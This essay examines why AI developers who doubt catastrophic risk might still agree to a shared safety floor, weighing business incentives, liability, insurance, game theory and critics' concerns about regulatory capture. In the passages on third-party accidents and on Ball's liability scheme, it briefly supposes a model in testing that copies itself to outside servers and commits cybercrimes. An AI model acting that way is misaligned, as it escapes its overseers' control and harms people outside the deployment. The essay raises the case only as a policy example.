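# Why AI developers who doubt catastrophic risk might still keep a shared safety floor

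## What a shared safety floor is and why a skeptic's reasons matter

A safety floor is a minimum level of safety work that rival AI developers all agree to maintain. These developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Safety work is what they do to stop their models from causing harm, such as testing models before release, guarding them against theft, reporting failures, and researching how to make later models behave as intended.

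Most arguments for a shared safety floor start from the risk of catastrophe. Many researchers, and the heads of several AI companies, fear that an advanced system could escape human control or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that shares this fear has an obvious reason to want a minimum that binds every rival. A skeptical developer, by contrast, builds advanced AI but gives catastrophic risk little or no weight in its decisions. It might still have ordinary business reasons to keep the floor, such as fewer lawsuits and more trusting customers. Whether those reasons are enough depends on costs and incentives, so we can ask that question without settling how likely catastrophe is.

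### Shares and practices

A floor can fix a share of resources, either researchers' time or computing power, or it can fix a list of practices.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, includes a share floor. The US government would require each leading company to use at least 25 percent of its computing power ("compute") for safety research. The requirement would start near 5 percent and rise once the scheme seemed to work. Safety research is hard to separate from research that makes models stronger, since much research does both, so companies would publish the results and code from everything they ran on safety compute, apart from approved exceptions. A company that counted product research toward its safety quota would then be paying for the chips and giving the findings to its competitors. The group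 concedes that companies may keep their best code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking it, which would make the experiments less useful.

This is a proposal for a law, but rivals could adopt the same numbers by agreement. Twenty-five percent would be a large jump. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites an Anthropic figure of about 6 percent of research compute in one week of 2026. The figure would be lower as a share of all the company's compute, which also serves customers. Earlier pledges and appeals were for higher shares. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling superintelligent systems. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) instead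 measures the volume of each company's publications. These figures are hard to compare, and anyone drafting a share floor must first define what it is a share of.

A safety floor also differs from a slowdown, because a minimum for one use of compute leaves a company free to use the rest as it likes. The AI Futures Project pairs its 25 percent safety minimum with a 70 percent minimum for serving outside customers, which leaves 5 percent for building stronger models and would slow development drastically. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the two ideas and uses "safety floor" only for a safety share that comes out of customers' compute and leaves capability research (the work of making models stronger) alone. Such a floor can even accompany faster development. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), racing companies that must all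 hold a 25 percent safety share raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, and customers get nothing. The model exaggerates this effect, because its companies get no reward for serving customers.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is a shared safety floor made up of practices. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Its four points center on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signers have since given themselves until December 31 to hire outside auditors, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

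An older list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more specific about the work. In it, companies promised to attack their own models in search of severe threats (red-teaming), to protect unreleased models from theft, and to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

A shared safety floor requires each company to keep the minimum on the understanding that the others will too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the testing organization METR, finds that developers' policies resemble one another in that each sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, requires testing for them, and promises tighter security when a model comes close. But similar policies alone don't make a floor, because a company that wrote its policy independently can also change it on its own.

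### Why rivals would want a common minimum

Safety work uses people and chips that could otherwise improve the product. Gan divides a developer's compute among three uses: capability research, safety research and serving customers. The shares add up to one, so increasing the share for safety reduces at least one of the others. Anthropic faces this constraint. It describes its compute in a securities filing as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

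Gan also roughly estimates how much a safety floor would delay a company's research or reduce service to its customers. The baseline company uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, and it needs 18 months to get from fully automated programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. Each percentage point that safety takes from capability research delays the finish by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. Halving the research share delays it by about four months. If the company instead raises safety to 14.8 percent by taking compute from customers, they lose the equivalent of about two months of average service. These numbers come from an assumed scenario, not measurements, but they suggest that a modest floor would use up little of a company's lead if that lead is long, and much of it if the closest rival is a few weeks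 behind.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI, starts from the advantages of being first: patents and secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce chips and talent. A company that cuts back on safety to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut back too. If they all do, each ends up in roughly the same place but with riskier products. A company can therefore want everyone to keep a minimum level of safety and still be unwilling to keep it alone. Askell and colleagues say that developers "cooperate" when they maintain an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Under such an agreement, they still compete over everything else.

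The argument holds only if being first is very valuable, and Askell and colleagues admit that it may not be. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh the leader's head start. When they do, companies have less reason to race and less need for a floor.

### Three kinds of skeptic

Developers can give catastrophe no weight for quite different reasons. The value to one company of its own work against catastrophe can be written as *p* × *d* × *e* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *L* is what the company would lose in one, *d* is the fraction of that loss left after discounting for how far off it is, and *e* is the fraction of the risk that the company's own work removes. The product is close to zero if *p*, *d* or *e* is close to zero. A developer that thinks catastrophe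 very unlikely sets *p* near zero, and one that thinks it distant sets *d* near zero. A developer may also accept the danger in full but set *e* near zero, because it believes rivals will build the same systems whatever it does.

A company's reasons for doubting catastrophic risk affect what it would sign. A company that thinks catastrophe very unlikely sees nothing to gain from a pact against it, so any case for the floor has to rest on business reasons alone. A company that thinks catastrophe is far off might accept a conditional promise. IFP, a US think tank, proposed one in 2026, under which developers would shift resources toward safety or customers only after automated AI research had passed a set risk threshold. A company that expects this to take decades gives up little by signing. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research,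 and similarly argues that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself may not mind the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

The company that thinks its own conduct changes nothing is the most promising partner of the three. Its *e* is small because it expects the others to continue as they are, so an agreement that bound them would raise *e*.

This last line of thought appears in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Gao and the other signers take the danger seriously and want governments to help. But the pressure they describe can lead even a company that fully agrees with the statement to behave just as a skeptic would.

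Statements of the other two views are harder to find among leaders of the largest developers, who have tended to say the opposite. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites OpenAI's Sam Altman, who in 2023 called the worst case "lights out" for humanity, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who that year put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Both men have since backed the September 2026 calls to slow development. Judging by what their leaders say, it would be wrong to call either company skeptical.

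The companies' conduct is less clear. Trout argues that the leading companies treat catastrophic risks as something to deal with when they arrive, citing press reports of rushed or late tests for dangerous abilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling superhuman systems. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Developers who sincerely worried about these risks might also have acted this way under deadline pressure. That is reason enough to define a skeptical developer by how much weight it gives catastrophe in its decisions, which may not match what its chief executive believes.

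Meta is a good example of how little one statement shows about whether a developer doubts catastrophic risk. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg defended the new audits at the White House in September 2026 by saying the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended. That is a business reason that even a complete skeptic could give. Yet two months earlier Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks."

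Few developers profess to doubt catastrophic risk, but the case for a floor should still rest on reasons a skeptic would accept, largely because a floor has to hold for every party. One company that gives catastrophe no weight can undercut the rest, and a company that worries today may have a new chief executive or an impatient investor next year. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-maximizing firms would slow to a safe pace without government. In its model, the firms pause because running too far ahead of safety is dangerous. A firm that sees no such danger lacks that motive to pause. Askell and colleagues make a related choice when they assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, but they consider it a useful worst case because most other motives push toward more care.

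### Business reasons and who gets the benefit

Six reasons remain for a company that leaves catastrophe out.

- **Liability.** A developer whose models do less harm should face fewer and smaller claims for damages.
- **Insurance terms.** An insurer that can see the difference may charge a careful developer less, or agree to cover risks that it would otherwise exclude.
- **Customer trust.** Businesses hand sensitive work more readily to a supplier they trust.
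- **Reliability.** Much of what makes a model safer also makes it fail less often at the job customers pay for.
- **Regulators' goodwill.** Officials who think an industry careful may write lighter rules for it.
- **Less misuse.** Safeguards that stop fraudsters and hackers from using a model spare its developer the scandal and the cleanup.

How strongly a reason motivates a developer to prevent a harm depends on who would suffer the harm and who would benefit from preventing it. For example, a retailer might pay a developer for a customer-service chatbot, which then makes up a ninety-day refund policy when a shopper asks about returning a pair of boots. The retailer honors the policy and loses money. Trout gives invented company policies as an example of the small, frequent accidents that AI already causes, and Air Canada lost a case over one. This is a product accident because the harm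 falls on the developer's own customer.

Now suppose the chatbot tells the shopper that the store across the street sells counterfeit boots. The fault in the model may be the same, but this is a third-party accident, because the injured store never bought the chatbot and has no contract to cancel. Trout calls this a "non-product accident" and gives a much larger example, in which a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Customers can respond to a product accident by taking their business elsewhere, which penalizes the developer to some degree even without a lawsuit. People who were never customers can't do this, so they depend far more on the courts.

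Suppose next that the developer fixes the fault and the retailer renews its contract. The renewal is a private benefit because it goes to the company that did the work. Shoppers who stop meeting invented policies may also come to trust chatbots in general, including those of rivals that spent nothing. That trust is a shared benefit, and the rivals are free riding because they gain from it without paying for it. Preventing third-party accidents can bring private benefits too. If the store across the street would have sued over the false claim, the developer that prevents the claim saves what the lawsuit would have cost.

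The six reasons therefore need to be judged separately on whether they make safety work worth its cost to a skeptical developer and whether they would keep that developer to an agreement it has signed.

Safety work can be worthwhile for a group of developers even when a developer acting alone would lose by doing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of four developers can do safety work that costs it 10. The work gives that developer a private benefit of 4 and gives all four developers, including the one doing it, a benefit of 3 each. A developer that acts alone gets back 7 and loses 3. If all four act, each gets 4 plus four times 3, or 16, and comes out 6 ahead. But a developer that quietly stops while the others continue still collects 9 and spends nothing, so it comes out 9 ahead. An agreement to do the work therefore benefits everyone, but each developer gains by breaking it.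 If the private benefit were 8 instead of 4, each developer would get back at least 11 for its 10 whatever the others did, and would do the work without any agreement.

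## The case that business reasons are enough

If business reasons are enough, the private benefit in the four-developer example is closer to 8 than to 4, and each developer would do the work whatever its rivals did. Hardly anyone defends this whole view, and some of the writers whose arguments support it would reject it. Askell and colleagues, for instance, think that the ordinary incentives for safety are weaker in AI than in most industries. Still, the arguments fit together well, and a developer can accept them all without believing in catastrophic risk.

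### Customers who pay for safety

The first part of the case, which comes from the economics of product safety, is that customers will pay more for a safer model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank wants a model to handle loan paperwork and expects a one in fifty chance each year of a failure that costs it $1 million. Its expected loss is $20,000 a year, so it will pay $20,000 a year less for this model than for one that never fails. A developer that halves the risk can charge $10,000 more. With a thousand such customers, it earns an extra $10 million a year, so the improvement is profitable if it costs less than that. The developer has this incentive even if nobody would sue it, because a riskier model sells for less.

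Askell and colleagues add that selling an unsafe product damages a company's reputation and can lead to litigation and burdensome regulation of the industry. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should therefore include the value of responsible development when it estimates its own profit.

This argument depends on several conditions. The developer must know how safe its product is. Customers must be able to find out too, either before they buy or by watching what goes wrong afterward. If a bank can't tell a model with a one-in-fifty risk from one with a one-in-a-hundred risk, the developer that halved the risk gets the old price and doesn't recover what it spent. Customers must also prefer the safer product and act on that preference, and the developer must look far enough ahead to care about its reputation. Finally, the harm must fall on customers,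 since a bank has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers.

Trout argues that safety is hard to separate from quality, which suggests that the conditions hold for many everyday failures. Hallucination, for example, in which a model presents an invention as fact, causes product accidents like the chatbot's made-up refund policy. It also discourages customers from using models for high-stakes work, such as the core business of a financial firm. A developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so developers have a strong reason to work on it, whether or not they call the work safety. Customers can also see such failures fairly easily. Trout points out that hallucination scores are widely available and that reviewers document unreliable code at length, though he thinks business customers have a harder time foreseeing what a model will do once they deploy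 it widely.

Competition might even produce too much safety. In some of the economic models that Trout reviews, companies sell such similar products that a small safety improvement is enough to take customers from a rival, so they spend more on safety than is socially efficient. When products differ more, each company acts more like a monopolist and spends too little. It is unclear which case describes AI developers. If their models are close substitutes, though, a modest floor against everyday failures would require less safety than competition already produces, and a skeptical developer could agree to it with almost no extra spending.

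Trout applies this argument only to frequent accidents that hurt customers or put them off buying. He doesn't think it works for tail risks, because preventing a rare and uncertain disaster gives a company no reliable edge in the market. An optimist can reply that the same work often reduces both kinds of risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reports that many of Anthropic's steps against catastrophic risk also made its models more reliable and controllable, which most businesses value. A developer that cared only about selling to businesses would then get some protection against disaster without meaning to. But Kahn doesn't measure the overlap, and it can't be complete, because some safety work, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, doesn't make the model any better at a bank's loan paperwork.

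### The race to the top

Developers also watch each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes to use this to start what he calls a "race to the top," in which one company adopts a safety practice and its rivals feel they have to match it.

Amodei's main example, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Anthropic worked on it for three or four years with no commercial use in sight and published the results. The work attracted recruits, and Amodei encouraged them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. Other companies then started interpretability teams. Amodei thinks the research inspired some of them, while others worried about their image: "No one wants to look like the irresponsible actor." Anthropic lost its advantage and had to find something new to lead on, which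 Amodei thinks is good for everyone.

A skeptical developer can join this race without sharing the leader's motive. It may think interpretability is a waste of money and still fund a team because the researchers it wants to hire keep asking about one. But if it only wants to look responsible, it will copy only the practices outsiders can see, and a small team that publishes occasionally may be enough. Practices that recruits and journalists can't observe, such as careful testing of models used only internally, should spread more slowly.

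Anthropic's other example is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first developer policy built on thresholds for dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies also built filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. If Anthropic is right about its influence, one company's voluntary practice became something close to a floor in under three years. However, Anthropic is judging its own influence, and its rivals were under much the same public pressure and might have written such policies anyway.

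Anthropic also admits that the method has limits. It could put its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in place on its own, but it thinks that some of the stricter measures it once planned might be impossible without collective action. In February 2026 it therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the recommendations in a separate section. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research center GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use the February change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

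### Making the market pay for more

Some writers would strengthen these incentives on purpose. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, propose doing so with insurance, independent audits, purchasing standards and the checks that investors make before they invest. They start from the observation that uncertainty about risk keeps large companies from adopting AI, and they write the value of an AI investment to a cautious buyer as

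RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return the buyer expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return (how widely it might vary), and λ is how much the buyer dislikes the variation. Suppose the buyer expects an average return of $10 million from each of two models, with standard deviations of $6 million and $2 million, and λ is 0.5. The first model is worth $7 million to the buyer and the second $9 million, so the developer of the steadier model can charge up to $2 million more for the same average return.

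The bank has difficulty telling two models apart, and an audit or a purchasing standard helps the developer prove that its model is the steadier one. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also note that AI vendors have kept up their sales by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. A vendor that has promised to pay for failures has an interest in preventing them. The approach has two weaknesses, both visible in the formula. E(X) leaves out harm to third parties unless someone adds it in, and buyers caught up in enthusiasm for AI act as though λ were small. Moreira Tomei and colleagues don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

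In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) instead proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they agree to meet private safety standards. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. Nobody could bring a tort claim (a civil suit for harm) against a certified developer over other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, noting that people defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company. Developers could still be sued over their own use of a model, for example if one escaped during testing and committed crimes.

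A skeptical developer could decide whether to join by comparing the cost of meeting the standard with the cost of the lawsuits it would avoid. Joining would also give it a certificate to show corporate customers, which Ball suspects could matter more to developers than an ordinary government fine.

The scheme also gives developers a reason to care about each other's conduct. Suppose two developers join the most lenient private body and one causes serious harm. If the commission finds that the body was negligent, it can revoke the body's license, and both developers lose their protection. A careful company therefore has reason to avoid a body that certifies careless companies.

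Ball's trade depends on the threat of lawsuits. Protection from misuse claims is worth little to a developer that expects few of them, so the developers least worried about misuse may be the least likely to join. Those that do join have less to fear from the courts, so the annual audit must provide much of the discipline that the threat of lawsuits used to provide.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

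If a skeptical company adopts the same safety practices for business reasons that its rivals adopt for fear of catastrophe, the companies may not need to settle their disagreement about the risk. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they can't agree on something abstract, they move to something more specific. For example, two voters can support the same speed limit, one because preventing injuries is worth the extra travel time and the other because nobody has a right to endanger other people.

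Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied this idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argued that people concerned with the harms AI already causes and people concerned with its long-term dangers could work together on policies both wanted without settling their deeper dispute. Rival developers are a harder case, because they compete for the same customers and each would like the others to bear more of the cost. But they could also adopt a list of practices without agreeing on why anyone should follow them.

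A shared safety floor might include a rule that two employees must approve any copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its training code before the copy leaves the company's secure servers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei gives two reasons for tight security. The first is that a future model might let an unskilled person do what now takes a PhD in virology, which would be disastrous if someone stole the model. The second is industrial espionage, because some of the methods used to build models are "$100 million secrets" that fit in a few lines of code. A developer who dismisses the first reason entirely can still sign on to the rule because of the second.

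Suppose the rule costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 2 percent. If the secret is worth $100 million, a skeptical company avoids an expected $8 million in losses each year, for a net gain of $3 million. A worried company gains more because it also counts the harm that a stolen model could do. Both companies therefore sign, without having to agree about catastrophic risk.

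### When the reasons come apart

One objection is that companies with different reasons for keeping the safety floor will want different things as soon as circumstances change. In this example, we can work out when that happens.

Suppose someone proposes a stricter rule that would cut the chance of theft from 2 percent to 1 percent for another $40 million a year. The skeptic refuses because it would save only $1 million more. The worried company accepts if it thinks a theft would do more than $4 billion of harm. In that case, the two companies agree only on the cheaper rule. But stopping the most capable thieves is likely to be expensive. According to a report by the research organization RAND, which Anthropic cites, security good enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible."

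The business and safety reasons for guarding a model can also diverge over time. Once rivals have discovered the same methods, the secret loses value, and when it is worth less than $62.5 million, the original rule costs the skeptic more than it saves. The old model may still be just as useful to a terrorist. The reasons diverge immediately if the skeptic decides to give its model away, perhaps to sell other services around it. A skeptic about to publish its weights has no reason to guard them, while a worried company would object to the publication far more than to a theft that nobody exploited.

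A company worried about catastrophe and a skeptical one may also disagree about reporting a break-in. The worried company wants victims to warn the government and other developers quickly, so they can prepare for misuse. The skeptic would rather keep quiet, because its customers might leave and a detailed report might reveal more of the secret it was trying to protect.

Careful drafting can deal with some of this. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. A promise to "keep important models secure" is abstract, and each company will interpret "important" according to its own reasons. The companies would do better to specify which test results bring a model under the rule, how many years the rule lasts, whether it still applies after the company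 stops selling the model, and who must be told about a break-in. They should settle these points early, while the skeptic still has valuable secrets to protect and therefore something to gain from signing.

Drafting has limits too. No list of specific rules covers every new case, and in an uncovered case the companies must rely on the reasons they disagree about. Even a clear rule only establishes what a company must do, and the company may lose its reason to comply. Once its secret is worthless, the skeptic is paying $5 million a year for protection it no longer wants, and it will keep paying only if breaking the agreement would cost it more.

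## The cases against relying on business reasons

Some critics of relying on business reasons want more safety work than such reasons would produce. They argue that competition outweighs them, or that companies end up funding the wrong research. Other critics think each company should look after its own product, and that a shared minimum would mostly help the largest companies keep rivals out.

### Why competition may win

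Askell and colleagues argue that pressure from customers, courts and regulators keeps drug companies from racing each other to the bottom, even though these companies also gain from reaching the market first. They expect this pressure to be weaker in AI.

Buyers often know too little to judge whether a model is safe. Passengers can't judge the software that flies their plane, and a bank can't easily judge a neural network whose decisions even specialists struggle to explain. The bank could observe how often the model fails, but people would suffer from those failures, and some can't be undone. The developer may not know much more. If it overestimates the safety of its model, it will unintentionally spend too little on precautions. A regulator with equally poor information may write rules that are too strict or too lax.

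Many of the harms also fall on outsiders. When a court buys software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, a biased prediction harms the defendant, who had no say in the purchase. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to trace to one company. Some may fall on future generations, who can't sue the company or switch to another supplier.

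Regulation could make up for some of this, but Askell and colleagues think AI is unusually hard to regulate. Officials need detailed technical knowledge, the systems can act faster than any official, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. They wrote in 2019, when hardly any laws dealt specifically with AI. Several governments have since passed such laws, which weakens their argument.

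Their last, more speculative reason is that a company that suddenly made many years' worth of progress might gain so large an advantage that it no longer needed to listen to customers. Courts could hold it liable after an accident only if the damage was small enough for it to pay for and the law had kept up with the technology.

Weak incentives leave each company free to respond to its rivals, and Askell and colleagues set out that choice as a game between two of them. Let *p* be the probability that one company gives to the other keeping the floor. It does better by keeping the floor too if

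*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

A company's payoff is *a* if both companies keep the floor, *b* if only that company keeps the floor, *c* if only that company drops the floor, and *d* if both drop it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 10, *b* is 0, *c* is 12 and *d* is 4. Each company does better by dropping the floor whatever its rival does, because 12 is more than 10 and 4 is more than 0. Both therefore drop it and get 4 each, although they would each have got 10 if both had kept it. This is a collective action problem, like the one the four developers faced earlier.

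Now suppose customers can see who dropped the floor. A company that drops it alone loses some of them, so *c* falls from 12 to 8. Some go to the rival that kept it, so *b* rises from 0 to 2. Keeping the floor is now the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Business reasons can therefore help even when they are too weak to make safety worthwhile for a company acting alone, because they can make cooperation possible if companies trust each other enough.

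Skeptical developers damage that trust. Askell and colleagues point out that a company which sees less risk also sees less to lose by not cooperating. Its cautious rivals know this, so they lower their estimate of *p*, and they may drop the floor even if the skeptic would have kept it. A close race has a similar effect, because saving a little time can then change who is ahead.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives Elon Musk as an example of how this pressure works. Musk, who runs xAI, recalled that he was slow to work on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that they were coming whatever he did. He reasoned that "you can either be a spectator or a participant" and chose to participate at full speed.

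Askell and colleagues expect companies to pay for some policing of their own, up to the value of what they would gain from cooperation. They also note that a real race has many rounds, so a company that breaks its word can face retaliation later. They don't claim that only a government can maintain a safety floor, and they suggest only in a footnote that self-regulation may need the backing of a government that can impose real penalties.

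Friedman's proposal would give rivals a stronger reason to police each other. If one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other leading developers must pay the rest, with the riskier ones paying more. For example, if a company worth $30 billion causes $50 billion of damage, its rivals owe $20 billion between them. A company that fears this liability will want to know how its competitors test their models. A developer that doubts catastrophic risk will care much less, because it expects never to owe anything. Friedman also concedes that his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable.

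### Paying for the wrong research

Even if every company kept the floor, it might consist mostly of work that does little to protect against the worst dangers. Trout expects developers to neglect rare disasters because preventing one wins no customers, and he thinks financial pressure makes this worse. He draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company takes great care if an accident is the most likely cause of its bankruptcy, but too little if poor profits are. Several leading developers are startups that spend far more than they earn. By one estimate Trout cites, OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024.

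For example, suppose a startup has a 20 percent chance of running out of money this year and a 0.1 percent chance of a ruinous accident. It can spend $50 million on growth, which would cut the chance of running out of money to 18 percent, or on safety, which would eliminate the accident risk. Growth improves the startup's odds of survival by about twenty times as much, so a company that wanted only to survive would choose growth, even if it believed the warning about the accident.

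Trout also cites research showing that people often round very small probabilities down to zero. Managers who hold a job for a few years and report profits every quarter also have little reason to prevent an accident that may happen after they leave.

Trout's evidence that AI companies in particular neglect rare disasters is weaker. Besides press reports, he uses a survey of machine learning researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. Seventy percent of respondents said safety research should get more or much more priority, compared with 68 percent the year before. One of the survey's two descriptions of safety research included work on biased AI as an example. With that example included, about as many respondents wanted more priority for safety, but fewer wanted "much more." Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part of safety research.

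That may be right, but the respondents were giving opinions about priorities, not reporting what companies spent, and their answers are now more than two years old. The survey is better evidence that researchers were dissatisfied than that any particular developer was neglecting tail risks.

Trout's other argument is about spillovers, the shared benefits of research. Suppose a new safety method costs $60 million to develop and saves a developer $1 in refunds and claims per customer. A single developer with 100 million customers would gain $40 million by paying for it. If four developers had 25 million customers each, none would pay for it alone, because each would spend $60 million to save $25 million. If one did and the others could copy the method, each of the others would save $25 million without paying for its development.

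Trout thinks much exploratory safety research has upfront costs and produces ideas, which are harder to keep from rivals than a data center. Friedman makes the same point about tools for detecting and restraining dangerous behavior in AI systems, which other companies can easily copy once someone releases them. Amodei was pleased that rivals took up Anthropic's interpretability research, but a company that cared only about profit might have regretted publishing it.

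However, spillovers are also a good business argument for a shared floor. If the four developers split the $60 million, each pays $15 million and saves $25 million. A skeptical developer would agree to that if the research prevents losses it thinks could happen.

The optimist's reply about overlapping work partly holds here too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Trout counts it as safety research, but it is also central to how companies build their best commercial models, and they have refined it extensively without any agreement to do so. Trout doubts, though, that refining known methods will be enough as models grow more capable. Many experts want entirely new designs, such as systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, and those would need long and uncertain research.

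This overlap is a problem for a floor set as a share of resources. A skeptic that must use 25 percent of its compute for safety will fill the quota with research that also improves its product, much of which it would have done anyway. A floor that requires particular tests for rare dangers would prevent this, but the skeptic would then be paying for work it considers useless and would no longer have a business reason to keep the agreement.

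### Each company for itself

David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, doubts that rivals need a common floor. In a September 2026 CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he left safety to the developers and said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic." Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks told companies that want to slow down that they don't need the government's permission.

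This is a reasonable position on product accidents, but a weaker one on third-party accidents, whose victims have no business to take elsewhere.

Sacks also thinks common rules would do harm through regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they govern. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering," according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). In March 2026, he said that requiring companies to get Washington's permission to release models would create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome" (MRC Free Speech America, 2026).

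In November Amodei proposed further legislation, including what Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls a "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called that plan regulatory capture too.

The charge is most convincing when a rule has a fixed cost. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of sales for a company that sells $20 billion a year, but 20% for a startup that sells $100 million. A floor set as a share of compute, such as a quarter, is fairer in this respect because a company with fewer chips has to commit fewer. It can still slow down a startup that needs every chip to catch up.

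Sacks adds that the United States shouldn't slow down. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard in July, he warned that the country could lose the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A floor that bound only American companies would raise costs for them but not for their Chinese rivals.

Some people who want regulation also worry about regulatory capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks it foolish to say AI needs no rules, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

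Anthropic answers, in a post kept by The Code/X Archive, that it tries to support rules that burden the leading companies and spare smaller ones. It notes that SB 53, a California safety law it supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and that the testing it has proposed would be stricter for the most advanced models. Clark made a similar case for thresholds in 2025, according to The Decoder.

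Albergotti, a technology journalist, thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere, but that doesn't address Sacks's objection. Sacks allowed in March that the company might have ideological motives and said the effect on new entrants would be the same. Thresholds that exempt companies below them are a better answer, but they also make the floor easier to undercut, because an exempt company can do less safety work and use the savings to catch up. Anyone designing a floor has to trade off protection against capture and protection against undercutting.

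In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a different reason to put less weight on what developers do. They consider AI transformative but expect people and organizations to adapt to it slowly, which limits how fast it can change society. They favor many defenses against AI risks, and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, is only one of them. They argue that the most neglected defense is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a bank that checks unusual payments is more resilient to AI fraud whichever model the fraudster uses.

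Suppose half of all AI fraud uses models from companies that have signed on to the floor. If the floor halves the fraud committed with those models, total AI fraud falls by a quarter, whereas better bank checks that stop half of all attempts would cut it by half. Resilience measures like these checks have the greatest advantage when many capable models come from companies outside the agreement.

This argument is about emphasis and is compatible with a safety floor. A skeptical developer might still cite it as a reason to spend less on making its own models safe, but would have little reason to pay for resilience instead. If the developer paid for better fraud checks at every bank, nearly all the benefit would go to the banks and their customers.

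### When competition law gets in the way

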